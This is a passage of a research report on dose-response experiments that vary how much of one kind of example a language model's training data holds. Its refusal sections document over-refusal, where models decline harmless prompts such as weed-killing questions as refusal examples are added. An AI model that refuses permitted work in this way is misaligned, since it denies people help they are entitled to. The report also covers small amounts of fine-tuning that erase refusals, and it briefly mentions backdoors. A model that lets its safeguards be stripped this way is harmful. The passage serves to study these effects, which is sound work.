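# Dose-response experiments on training data: what happens when the share of one behavior is varied

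## What a dose-response experiment is and how the dose is set

A dose-response experiment on training data measures how a language model's behavior depends on the amount of one kind of example in its training data. The experimenter trains several copies of one model on data that differ only in that amount, gives every copy the same test, and plots the result against the amount. The examples may be refusals of harmful requests, toxic forum posts, computer code, bad medical advice, or documents that an attacker has planted. Developers want such curves because they have to decide how many refusals to include in a training set and how much effort to put into filtering out toxic text. Comparing only a model trained with the examples and one trained without them would not show the effect of intermediate amounts.

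The vocabulary and layout of a dose-response experiment come from toxicology. There, the dose is the amount and condition of exposure to a chemical, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines the responses as the health effects that depend on it. *Simple, robust and near optimal designs*, a 2026 paper on laboratory assays, describes the usual layout as a control plus several increasing doses, with replicates at each. For a language model, the control is a copy whose training data contain none of the targeted examples, and a replicate is another training run at the same dose.

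### Training in brief

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage, typically on thousands of prompts with example answers, that shapes how the model responds to people. In both stages, each batch of examples is followed by a small adjustment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment is a training step, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Much of the fine-tuning in this field uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The rank sets how many weights LoRA adds.

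A random seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, such as the order of the examples or the initial values of new weights. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model. A data mixture is the composition of the training set, such as its shares of web text, code and books. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) write the mixture as a list of non-negative shares that sum to one. This constraint causes several problems, which are covered later in the report.

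The compute required largely determines which training stage an experimenter can vary. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, pretrained models on varying amounts of code. Their models had only about 374 million parameters, but they estimated that repeating the work would take roughly 750 days on one of Google's TPU chips. Fine-tuning with LoRA takes far less compute. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, needed two graphics processors to fine-tune models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

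### Several doses, one recipe, one test

From here on, "dose" means the percentage of training examples or tokens that are of the targeted type. "Count" means their absolute number, and "clean data" means the rest of the training set. A dose curve plots a measured behavior against dose or count, and each point requires at least one trained model.

The share of a behavior can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. Suppose refusals average 50 tokens and ordinary answers 450. If 10% of the examples are refusals, only about 1.2% of the tokens are in refusals. The actual share can also differ from the intended share during a run, because some pipelines draw each example at random with a set probability instead of fixing the number of examples beforehand.

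Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, followed the basic layout closely. Each training set held 6,000 medical questions with answers, and the share of subtly harmful answers was set to one of eleven values from 0 to 100%. Kaplan fine-tuned a copy of the open model Qwen3.5-9B on each set for two epochs, with the same LoRA rank and learning rate, and then asked every copy the same questions.

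The experiment uses a single recipe because the recipe can determine whether a dose has a visible effect. If recipe and dose changed together, readers could not tell which one had caused a change in the curve. *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026) shows the effect of the recipe in a related problem, detecting test questions that have leaked into fine-tuning data. With the leak held at one level in a 410-million-parameter model, a detector that looks at the model's outputs did no better than chance after three epochs of LoRA at rank 8. At rank 256 it was right 91.5% of the time, and at rank 8 it reached 92.0% after 20 epochs.

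### Curve shapes

The simplest dose curve is a straight line, on which each extra percentage point of targeted data changes the behavior by the same amount. A threshold curve stays flat over a range of doses and then changes abruptly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports such changes in how models learn facts, both as the mixing ratio varies and as the model grows. A saturating curve climbs early and then levels off at saturation, the range in which more targeted data no longer changes the behavior. Some curves rise and then fall. Petty and colleagues found this pattern in arithmetic scores, which peaked when code made up 40 to 50% of a fixed amount of data.

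The same set of trained models can produce two different dose-response curves. Kaplan's models shifted steadily with the dose when they answered immediately, but showed no detectable shift at doses up to 75% when they reasoned first.

For curves that start flat, climb and flatten again, toxicologists have a standard formula. Ritz, Baty and colleagues (2015), in *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, describe the log-logistic family as by far the most used, and its four-parameter member can take this form:

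f(x) = c + (d − c) / (1 + (e / x)^b)

Here x is the dose and f(x) the measured behavior. The baseline c is the result at a dose of zero, and the maximum d is the level that a rising curve approaches at high doses. The half-effect dose e, or ED50, is the dose that carries the behavior halfway from c to d. The steepness b sets how abruptly the change happens around e. (Ritz and colleagues put the fraction the other way up, as x / e, so in their version a rising curve has a negative b.)

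A model might give harmful answers 5% of the time at baseline and 45% at most, with a half-effect dose e of 10%. At that dose the rate is 25% for any steepness b. With b = 2, a dose of 5% gives a rate of 13% and a dose of 20% gives 37%. With b = 8, the same two doses give 5.2% and 44.8%, which most experimenters would call a threshold. A threshold curve and a smooth S-curve can therefore be the same function with different values of b, and experimenters need doses near e to tell them apart.

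When the dose is a share, it cannot exceed 100%, so the curve may not reach its maximum at any dose the experimenter can give, in which case d is an extrapolation. The formula also has four free numbers, so a sweep of four doses leaves no extra data for checking the fit. Finally, the curve cannot change direction. Ritz and colleagues list other functions that can, as well as one with strictly no effect below a certain dose.

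That last case, a dose with no effect at all, is very hard to establish. A threshold here means the lowest dose at which a given test detects a change, so it depends on the test as well as the model. *CANARY* (2026) fine-tuned small models under identical settings on medical data containing various shares of harmful advice. A test of the models' internal activity identified the affected models at a dose of 1%, while a test of their generated text detected nothing below 7.5%.

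Toxicologists have argued over this for decades. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), from the UK Committee on Toxicity, reviews the case against the traditional "no observed adverse effect level", which is the dose at which a study found no statistically significant effect. That level has to be one of the doses the study used, and it tends to be higher in studies with fewer animals. In experiments on training data, the number of test questions matters in the same way as the number of animals. With Kaplan's questions, a shift of about 3 percentage points was detectable in a model whose answers hardly varied, but only shifts of 6.5 to 11 points were detectable where answers varied more. Halving those figures would take four times as many questions.

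The committee describes an alternative called the benchmark dose. The experimenter chooses an effect size beforehand, fits a curve, and reads off the dose that produces that effect. In the example above with b = 2, a rise of 5 points corresponds to a dose of 3.8%. Unlike thresholds, benchmark doses can at least be compared sensibly between experiments with different numbers of test questions.

### Replacement and additive designs

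There are two common ways to raise a dose. In a replacement design the total amount of data stays fixed, so targeted examples displace other data. In an additive design the other data stay fixed, so targeted examples enlarge the training set. Petty and colleagues ran both (they call the replacement design "competitive") and wrote the arithmetic out. With m for the share of code,

code tokens = m × total tokens
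language tokens = (1 − m) × total tokens

In the replacement design the total is constant and these two lines are the whole story. In the additive design the number of language tokens is constant, and rearranging the second line gives

total tokens = language tokens / (1 − m)

Both of their series start from 132 billion tokens of ordinary text. The formulas then give these amounts, in billions of tokens:

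| Code share | Replacement: code | Replacement: language | Additive: code | Additive: language | Additive: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 132 | 0 | 132 | 132 |
| 20% | 26.4 | 105.6 | 33 | 132 | 165 |
| 50% | 66 | 66 | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| 90% | 118.8 | 13.2 | 1,188 | 132 | 1,320 |

Petty and colleagues stopped their additive series at 50% because a 90% dose would have needed ten times the data, as the bottom right corner shows.

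The replacement design holds the total amount of data and computation constant, but it confounds more code with less language. At 90% code, the model has read a tenth of the ordinary text that the control has, and it may do badly on a test because it cannot parse the question. Petty and colleagues also objected that the design is unrealistic, because a developer who wants better coding usually adds code without removing other data. The additive design avoids the shortage of language, but it confounds more code with more data of any kind and with longer training. Their additive runs went from 1 million steps at 0% code to 2 million at 50%.

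To account for the longer training, they also trained a language-only baseline for each additive mixture, using the same total number of tokens. Comparing the 50% model, which has 264 billion tokens, with the 132-billion-token control shows the effect of adding code, while comparing it with the 264-billion-token baseline shows the effect of adding code instead of more text. The second comparison is again a replacement design, with a larger total. The two comparisons can give opposite results, since code may help compared with adding nothing but hurt compared with adding the same amount of text.

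Mao and Du's constraint makes this precise. Suppose the test result is a weighted average of what pure targeted data would give (β₁) and what pure clean data would give (β₂), with x as the targeted share:

y = β₁x + β₂(1 − x) = β₂ + (β₁ − β₂)x

The slope of the dose curve is β₁ − β₂. A replacement sweep can't isolate β₁ because it only measures how much better or worse the targeted data are than the data they replace. The same code would look far more useful if it replaced gibberish instead of web text. Mao and Du also include a term proportional to x(1 − x) to allow for combinations whose effect is greater than the sum of their parts. This term is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, so it can by itself make a curve rise and then fall. When they reanalyzed 512 small models trained on mixtures of 17 sources, they found that several sources that looked weak alone were useful in combination,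 especially with web text.

### Share, count and total

In fine-tuning experiments that add data, researchers usually calculate the dose from counts. If they add n targeted examples to N clean ones, the dose is n / (N + n). Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions. Adding 500 made the safety share 500 / 20,500, or 2.4% of the training set, and adding 2,000 made it 2,000 / 22,000, or 9.1%. Four times the count gave a little less than four times the share because the denominator also grew. The gap widens with larger additions, and results that form a straight line when plotted against the count form a curve when plotted against the share.

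The same 500 examples in a training set of 2,000,000 are 0.025%, about a hundredth of the dose. Which of the two numbers should someone with two million examples go by, the 500 or the 2.4%? The sweep by Bianchi and colleagues cannot tell them, because count and share rose together throughout. Nor can any other single sweep. The share equals the count divided by the total, so fixing one of the three quantities leaves the other two to move together:

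| Held fixed | What moves |
|---|---|
| Total (replacement design) | Count and share rise together, and clean data shrink |
| Clean data (additive design) | Count, share and total all rise |
| Count | Share falls as the total rises |
| Share | Count and total rise together |

Separating the effect of the count from that of the share takes at least two sweeps that hold different quantities fixed. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran such a pair in *Homeopathic Learning*, using one kind of targeted example. In one sweep they kept 5,000 targeted examples and added up to 100,000 clean ones; in the other they kept the total at 30,000 and varied the share. Across their experiments, the same share could have a strong effect in a large training set and none in a small one. A share on its own, such as "5% harmful data", is therefore an incomplete description of a dose. A count on its own may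 be incomplete too, although some backdoors (hidden behaviors that a cue in the input sets off) have needed roughly the same count whatever the share.

### What else can change with the dose

Even when the share, count and total are recorded, two doses can differ in unintended ways, such as in the questions they contain. If the harmful examples are about medicine and the clean ones about cooking, a higher dose also means more medicine. Kaplan avoided this by using matched prompts. The published data had a correct and a harmful answer to each of the same 6,000 questions, and raising the dose replaced correct answers with harmful ones.

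Kaplan's doses were also nested, meaning that each larger dose contained all the harmful answers of the smaller ones. If each dose were drawn separately, the 25% set might include more blatant examples than the 50% set, and the curve would dip for a reason unrelated to the amount. The drawback of nesting is that if the first draw is odd, every dose is affected, and only a second series from a different draw would reveal it.

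Experimenters also need to control the number of training steps, because at a fixed number of epochs a larger training set means more steps. Clarke and colleagues' largest mixture was 21 times the size of their smallest, so they trained one copy on the targeted examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took. That copy did not pick up the behavior, so extra training could not explain why the mixture had taught it. They did not run this check for the intermediate mixtures, which is a minor limitation. Bianchi and colleagues trained all their models for four epochs but kept the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) from each run that did best on held-out examples, so the copies they compared may have come from different points in training.

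Very low doses raise a related problem because a model learns from one batch at a time. With 64 examples per batch, a dose under 1.6% means that the average batch contains less than one targeted example. Clarke and colleagues saw the effect weaken again at doses that low.

Repetition is easier to overlook. Targeted data are often scarce, and an experimenter who wants a bigger dose from a limited pool has to use the same examples again. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give the relation, with r for the number of times the model sees each targeted token:

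r = share × total tokens / distinct targeted tokens

With 50 million distinct tokens of German and 5 billion training tokens, a share of 10% means 10 passes over the German text, and 20% means 20. Across more than 2,000 runs, Sedova and colleagues found that the number of repetitions, not the share, determined when a model began to overfit, meaning that it memorized the examples and did worse on new text in the same language. The same share could therefore be harmful with a small pool but safe with a large one. If a dose curve turns downward at the highest doses, repetition may be the cause. The remedy is to report distinct examples and total exposures separately, or to use a pool large enough for the highest dose.

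The average dose doesn't specify when in training the model sees the examples, so appending the targeted examples to the end of the file is a different experiment from shuffling them in. Petty and colleagues shuffled code and text together, which is the usual choice. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) compares four schedules that all set the average share of a supplementary data source at 0.5%: constant, falling to zero, rising from zero, and falling to zero by the halfway point. Mathematics scores barely differed (24.0 to 24.8% on the main measure), while coding accuracy improved further when the supplement ended halfway. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), ordering the data by word frequency left models about 14 points worse than random order on one narrow point of grammar, phrases such as "at most three", with smaller losses on a few others. *Fresh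 in memory* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity shows how recently it trained on a given piece of information.

Chance can also produce an apparent dose effect. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same models on the same data with five seeds. In the worst case, the share of unsafe requests that a model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. If a sweep has one run per dose, a nine-point gap between neighboring doses could therefore come from the seed alone. Measures of cognitive bias in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) were even less stable, with some seeds near zero and others much higher, although averages over seeds showed steady patterns. Petty and colleagues trained five seeds for every mixture. Kaplan ran a second seed at only two doses, 75% and 100%,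 and the repeats agreed with the originals within their margins of error.

The zero point of the curve also needs to be a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning changes behavior even when the data are harmless. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on two general instruction sets without any safety-related questions, and in every case the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the originals. The increase was much smaller when they fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, so most of it came from the new content and not from the mechanics of training. Kaplan therefore compared every dose with a copy fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers. The untouched model refused 87% of harmful requests and this 0% copy refused 79%, a difference within the noise of a 35-question test. But if the curve had started from the untouched model, those eight points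 would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice.

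## Refusal examples reduce harm early and over-refusal keeps growing

A refusal example pairs a harmful request with a reply that declines it. Developers include these examples in fine-tuning data because a model that has learned only to follow instructions will follow harmful ones too. The known side effect is over-refusal, where the model starts to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How can I kill weeds?" An experiment on refusals therefore needs two dose curves, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests that resemble them.

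### The 2023 sweep

Bianchi and colleagues ran the early experiment on this question, an additive sweep. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rephrase them as instructions and write safe replies, most of them refusals. The doses ran from 0.5% (100 examples) to 9.1% (all 2,000). They repeated the sweep on three open models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, and found similar patterns.

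With no safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the experimenters checked by hand. Harmfulness scores, assigned by a second model, fell with only 100 safety examples, and most of the improvement came by 500 to 1,000. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. A developer who checked only harm and general ability would have seen no reason to stop adding refusals.

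Over-refusal is the reason to stop adding safety examples. It grew with their number on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, and at 2,000 examples the model responded to more than half of the prompts with exaggerated caution. The test had only 50 prompts, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Bianchi's team suspected that the training set contained too few harmless prompts like those in XSTest, and later experiments support this.

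The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. When Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the rephrased instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"), the models followed harmful instructions more often. So 500 safety examples reduce harm less if they take a different form from the requests the model will later receive.

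### Bare refusals and explained refusals

A typical refusal combines a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") with a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026) separated the two in *Refuse without Refusal*. They took safety examples from the 2023 dataset and had a language model rewrite each reply in three versions: the statement alone, the rationale alone, and the statement followed by the rationale. They then fine-tuned four base models (models with only pretraining) on general instructions plus 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples.

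With bare statements, no model complied with more than 5% of the requests in either of two harmful test sets, whatever the count. The harm curve had therefore saturated at or before the first point. Compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts, in percent, looked different:

| Model | Training replies | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement | 48 | 32 | 24 | 16 |
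| | Rationale | 71 | 75 | 71 | 70 |
| | Both | 39 | 37 | 36 | 35 |
| Mistral-7B | Statement | 56 | 48 | 43 | 41 |
| | Rationale | 75 | 71 | 71 | 68 |
| | Both | 49 | 48 | 47 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Statement | 50 | 40 | 42 | 40 |
| | Rationale | 68 | 68 | 60 | 60 |
| | Both | 44 | 34 | 43 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Statement | 31 | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| | Rationale | 65 | 66 | 55 | 54 |
| | Both | 37 | 39 | 36 | 34 |

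The contrast is clearest in Llama, whose compliance with harmless prompts fell by two thirds between 256 and 2,048 examples with bare statements but hardly at all with rationales. The other three models lost 10 to 15 points with bare statements and 7 to 11 with rationales. Qwen lost 11 either way, though on OKTest, a second set of harmless prompts, it lost 33 points with statements and 18 with rationales. Rationales reliably raise compliance at a given number of examples, but they reduce the decline as examples are added only in some models.

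The rows for "both" are nearly flat, even though most of the replies in the 2023 dataset had that form and over-refusal in the 2023 sweep kept climbing. The range of doses probably explains the difference. Kim and Kim's smallest set has 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones, a dose of 20%, which is more than twice the largest dose in the 2023 sweep. Most of the increase in over-refusal had probably happened at doses below 20%.

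With 256 rationale-only examples, Llama complied with 6% of one set of malicious requests, compared with 2% for the other two versions, but by 2,048 examples it complied with none. Even this version was more cautious than it had to be, since Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of the XSTest prompts and 4 to 7% of the harmful prompts.

### Why the two curves part

Some of the divergence is plain arithmetic. Let z be the log-odds of a refusal, the logarithm of the chance that the model refuses divided by the chance that it answers. Then

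P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that after some training z is 4 for a typical harmful request and −1 for a typical harmless look-alike, and that further refusal examples raise both by the same amount:

| Increase in z | Harmful request refused | Look-alike refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 73.1% |

A uniform drift toward refusing would be enough to make one curve level off while the other keeps climbing. It would barely change the refusal rate on harmful requests, which is already near its maximum, but would greatly raise the rate on harmless look-alikes, which is in the middle of the range.

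The model also has less to learn about harmful requests as the dose rises. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal for training. In all three models they tried, fine-tuning on the requests the model had answered left fewer unsafe responses than fine-tuning on those it had already refused. As a training set of refusals grows, a rising share of the new examples are requests the model already refuses.

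The usual explanation for why refusals spread to harmless requests is that the model learns surface cues. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains a harmful intention, but it also contains "create a video" and "can you help me", and training on a refusal teaches the model to associate all of it with refusing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by having OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safety guardrails refused 4% of these harmless remainders. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless data carried four fifths of the weight in training, it still refused 71% of them, but only 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped several of the original details. The surface-cue explanation predicts this drop, because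 the paraphrases share less wording with the training requests.

Kim and Kim started with 256 rationale-only examples and added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 whose request contained a particular keyword, such as "shoot". Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts then fell from 88% to 72%, but it did not change when the statements were attached to a different keyword. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance with "money" prompts fell from 60% to 36% when the statements were attached to "money", but it also fell to 42% when they were attached to "drug", "kill", "steal" or "shoot".

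The rationale-only models trained on exactly the same harmful requests but refused harmless prompts less often, so alarming words in the requests are not enough on their own to cause over-refusal. Over-refusal also seems to depend on whether the model can link those words to a uniform reply. A stock opening is the same for every request, so one word can be enough to predict it, whereas a rationale has to fit the particular request. Two further variants fit this reading. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale cut Llama's XSTest compliance from 71 to 44%, although the phrase is not a refusal. Spreading the refusals over 15 different wordings raised compliance from 39 to 55%. Rationales cut to a single sentence did as well as full ones, so the length of the reply was not the cause.

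Surface cues don't fully explain over-refusal. They don't explain why Qwen and Gemma did worse at higher counts even with rationales. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 refusals of one kind of request, political manipulation and propaganda, with no harmless examples. Refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, even though its prompts, which concern such things as shooting photos and killing weeds, share few cues with the training requests. Unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26.3% to 0.1%. Both changes suggest that the model became more likely to refuse any request, like the uniform drift in the arithmetic example.

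### Where over-refusal levels off

Over-refusal doesn't always keep growing. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 general instructions, then on safety examples in a separate stage. Safety examples always made up 100% of that second stage, so only their count varied. As the count rose from 600 to 1,800, unsafe responses fell from 2.75% to 0.70%, with most of the drop complete by 1,000. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%, a difference within the noise for 500 test prompts.

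The same group also tested larger amounts of data. They fine-tuned models on a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT, a collection of harmful requests with safe replies, and on its two full versions, which have 19,000 and 26,000 examples. Going from the sample to a full version changed average over-refusal on five public tests by between −3 and +5 points, depending on the model and version. Over-refusal was therefore close to saturation, since the number of examples had grown eight- to elevenfold.

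But the plateau can be high: in those dataset comparisons, Llama refused about half of the harmless test prompts at both sizes. It refused roughly 12% in the smaller sweep, which used a different test set and smaller weight adjustments per training step. Once there are thousands of examples, the training recipe and the test set apparently affect the refusal rate more than the number of examples does. Rates are also hard to compare across papers, because Kim and Kim's judge counted partial or overcautious answers as failures to comply, while Xue's group searched replies for stock refusal phrases.

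Together with the 2023 sweep, these results suggest that over-refusal also levels off, but later than harm does. With bare refusal statements, however, over-refusal in Llama showed no sign of leveling off by 2,048 examples.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

If over-refusal comes from learning the wrong boundary, examples from the harmless side should reduce it. Li and colleagues varied two quantities in a grid, the number of harmful requests with safe replies and the number of look-alikes, which are harmless prompts with alarming wording and helpful answers. Each cell below gives over-refusal first and unsafe responses second, in percent. The first column comes from the sweep without look-alikes.

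| Safety examples | No look-alikes | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.0 / 1.00 | 3.2 / 1.90 | 2.2 / 1.55 | 1.0 / 1.50 |
| 1,200 | 12.0 / 0.85 | 4.0 / 1.45 | 2.8 / 1.10 | 1.8 / 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 12.2 / 0.80 | 5.0 / 1.15 | 4.2 / 1.10 | 1.6 / 1.05 |

The first 600 look-alikes removed between 59 and 75% of the over-refusal. They also raised the rate of unsafe responses by up to 0.9 points, but adding more look-alikes did not raise it further. Extra safety examples increased over-refusal when there were 600 look-alikes (3.2, 4.0, 5.0%) and made little difference when there were none. Varying only the number of safety examples would not have shown this interaction.

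These percentages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the same process generated the test and training look-alikes. On five public tests, a model trained on 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 look-alikes refused 28% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 56% for a model trained on 2,400 safety examples alone. Training on 2,400 look-alikes alone lowered over-refusal to 18% but raised unsafe responses to 27%, compared with 4% for the mixture.

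Look-alikes work best when they closely match the refused requests. Xue and colleagues turned their harmless remainders into 248 training examples with helpful answers and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions. Before any safety training, the Llama 3 model refused 5% of ordinary user requests and 0% of grade-school math problems. After refusal training that included the general instructions, it refused 57% and 96%. With the 248 matched examples instead, it refused 21% and 1%, but it complied with more of one set of harmful requests (8.0% against 1.4%). When the experimenters loosened the match by having GPT-4o remove one detail from each example, most of the advantage disappeared, and refusals of ordinary requests rose to 55%.

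The same remedy works for the political refusals. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts, each pair on one political subject, with one prompt asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. Adding about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts to training cut refusals on held-out pairs from 33% to 4% for legitimate prompts and from 92% to 88% for manipulative ones.

### When safety data weakens refusals

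All of these doses presuppose that the safety examples really contain safe replies. Zhang and colleagues show what can happen otherwise. They fine-tuned three models that already had safety training on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, translation and programming, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. That came to between about 70 and 100 safety examples per run, drawn at random from one of two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. Unsafe responses to harmful requests, averaged over the seven tasks, were as follows:

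| Model | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 88.3% |

The same nominal dose of about 1% cut Llama's unsafe responses by more than half with one dataset and nearly tripled them with BeaverTails. Zhang's group attributes the increase to low-quality examples in BeaverTails, such as a reply that goes along with a request to put something unpleasant in another person's food. A random sample from the dataset therefore includes some harmful compliance. The group's filtering results support this explanation. Llama's rate of unsafe responses with BeaverTails fell from 59% to 28% when the group kept only refusals of harmful requests, balanced across types of harm. The group's own method, which also favors requests that the model currently handles badly, lowered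 the rate to 14%.

They then varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on mathematics problems. With randomly chosen BeaverTails examples, safety got worse as the share rose. With Aegis, a small share improved safety a lot. In some cases a larger share made unsafe responses more common again, possibly because the model overfitted to the few kinds of harm in the sample. Where safety improved, over-refusal generally rose too.

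The BeaverTails result belongs to an older line of work on the reverse problem of how little fine-tuning it takes to undo refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that general instruction data can weaken refusals even when it contains nothing explicitly harmful. Eiras and colleagues later concluded in *Do as I Do (Safely)* (2025) that people who fine-tune on ordinary tasks are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. Zhang and colleagues dispute this, attributing the result to models with strong initial safety training and to low learning rates (the learning rate scales each weight adjustment). In their own runs, raising the learning rate tenfold greatly increased the loss of refusals in all three models on most tasks. It also usually improved task performance, which gives users a reason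 to raise it.

Their BeaverTails runs also give a rough upper limit on how many harmful examples are needed to do serious damage. Only some of the 70 to 100 added examples were harmful, so fewer than 100 among 7,000 to 10,000 harmless ones were enough to bring Llama's average rate of unsafe responses to 59%. That rate covers only lost refusals, not the broader misbehavior that harmful advice can cause. It also varied widely by task. It rose from 16% to 79% when the added examples were mixed with commonsense questions, but stayed at 14% when they were mixed with translation exercises.

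## Toxic text in pretraining makes output more toxic and toxicity easier to remove

Developers often filter toxic text (rude, hateful or threatening) out of web data before pretraining. This makes the pretrained model less toxic. But most models are trained further before anyone uses them, and a 2025 experiment suggests that toxicity is easier to remove from a model pretrained on some toxic text than from one pretrained on almost none.

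### What filtering removes

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large public collection of web pages, and on three filtered versions of it. Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, rated every document, and each filter dropped the documents above a cutoff. The models then wrote 25 continuations per prompt. The last three columns give the chance that at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5:

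| Cutoff | Documents kept | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

With harmless prompts, the mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and achieved more than half of the total reduction in toxicity. The stricter filters removed another 63% of the documents to achieve the rest. Only about 0.6% of C4 documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, so most of the text the strict filters removed was probably harmless, according to the classifier's scores.

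Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text by and about marginalized groups, whose toxicity is often overestimated by classifiers. Human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic on average, but after strong detoxification they often disagreed with the classifier's remaining toxic labels.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured more of the drawbacks of filtering out toxic text. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered at five toxicity cutoffs, which kept between 98% and 61% of the data, and fine-tuned each model on the same tasks. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognizing toxicity, which content moderation requires. Relative to no filter, average question-answering performance changed by +0.2 at the mildest cutoff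 and −2.7 at the strictest.

Stricter filters also shrink the training set, which could explain part of that loss but probably not all of it. An inverse filter, which dropped the *least* toxic 8%, also shrank the training set, yet it raised question answering by 1.7 and gave the best toxicity recognition of all. The toxic documents also had higher text quality on average, and books were the most toxic source. A toxicity filter therefore removes some good writing along with the abuse, and these studies can't separate the effects of removing each.

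*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022) also gave an early sign that toxic text can help with detoxification. Park and Rudzicz trained a copy of the small model GPT-2 on the most toxic 5% of a web collection, then made the original model avoid words that the copy favored. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 38.9% to 29.5%. Training on the least toxic 5% worked better (11.2%), and combining the two approaches, with a copy trained on the most toxic 2%, lowered the rate to 5.8%. In these experiments, however, only the separate copy was trained on the toxic text.

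### Adding 4chan to clean text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of toxic text in a model's pretraining data. (They are not the Li and colleagues who tested harmless look-alikes.) They pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of clean C4 text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an unrestrained anonymous forum. The dose rose from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, with two seeds per dose, and the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. If the clean text came to 20.1 billion tokens, the top dose may have been closer to 22%, because a 25% share would require a total of 26.8 billion.

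Before any detoxification, toxicity rose as the dose increased from 0 to 20%. Perspective API scored continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw toxic endings. Raising the dose from 0 to 10% increased the score, out of 100, from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

The models also got steadily better at recognizing toxic text as the dose increased, in line with the results of Longpre's group. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy among models trained on equal numbers of tokens rose from 31.2% at a dose of 0 to 32.8% at a dose of 20%, then fell to 31.4% at a dose of 25%. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so these scores had little room to fall. The models' average on eight other tests was 51 or 52% at every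 dose.

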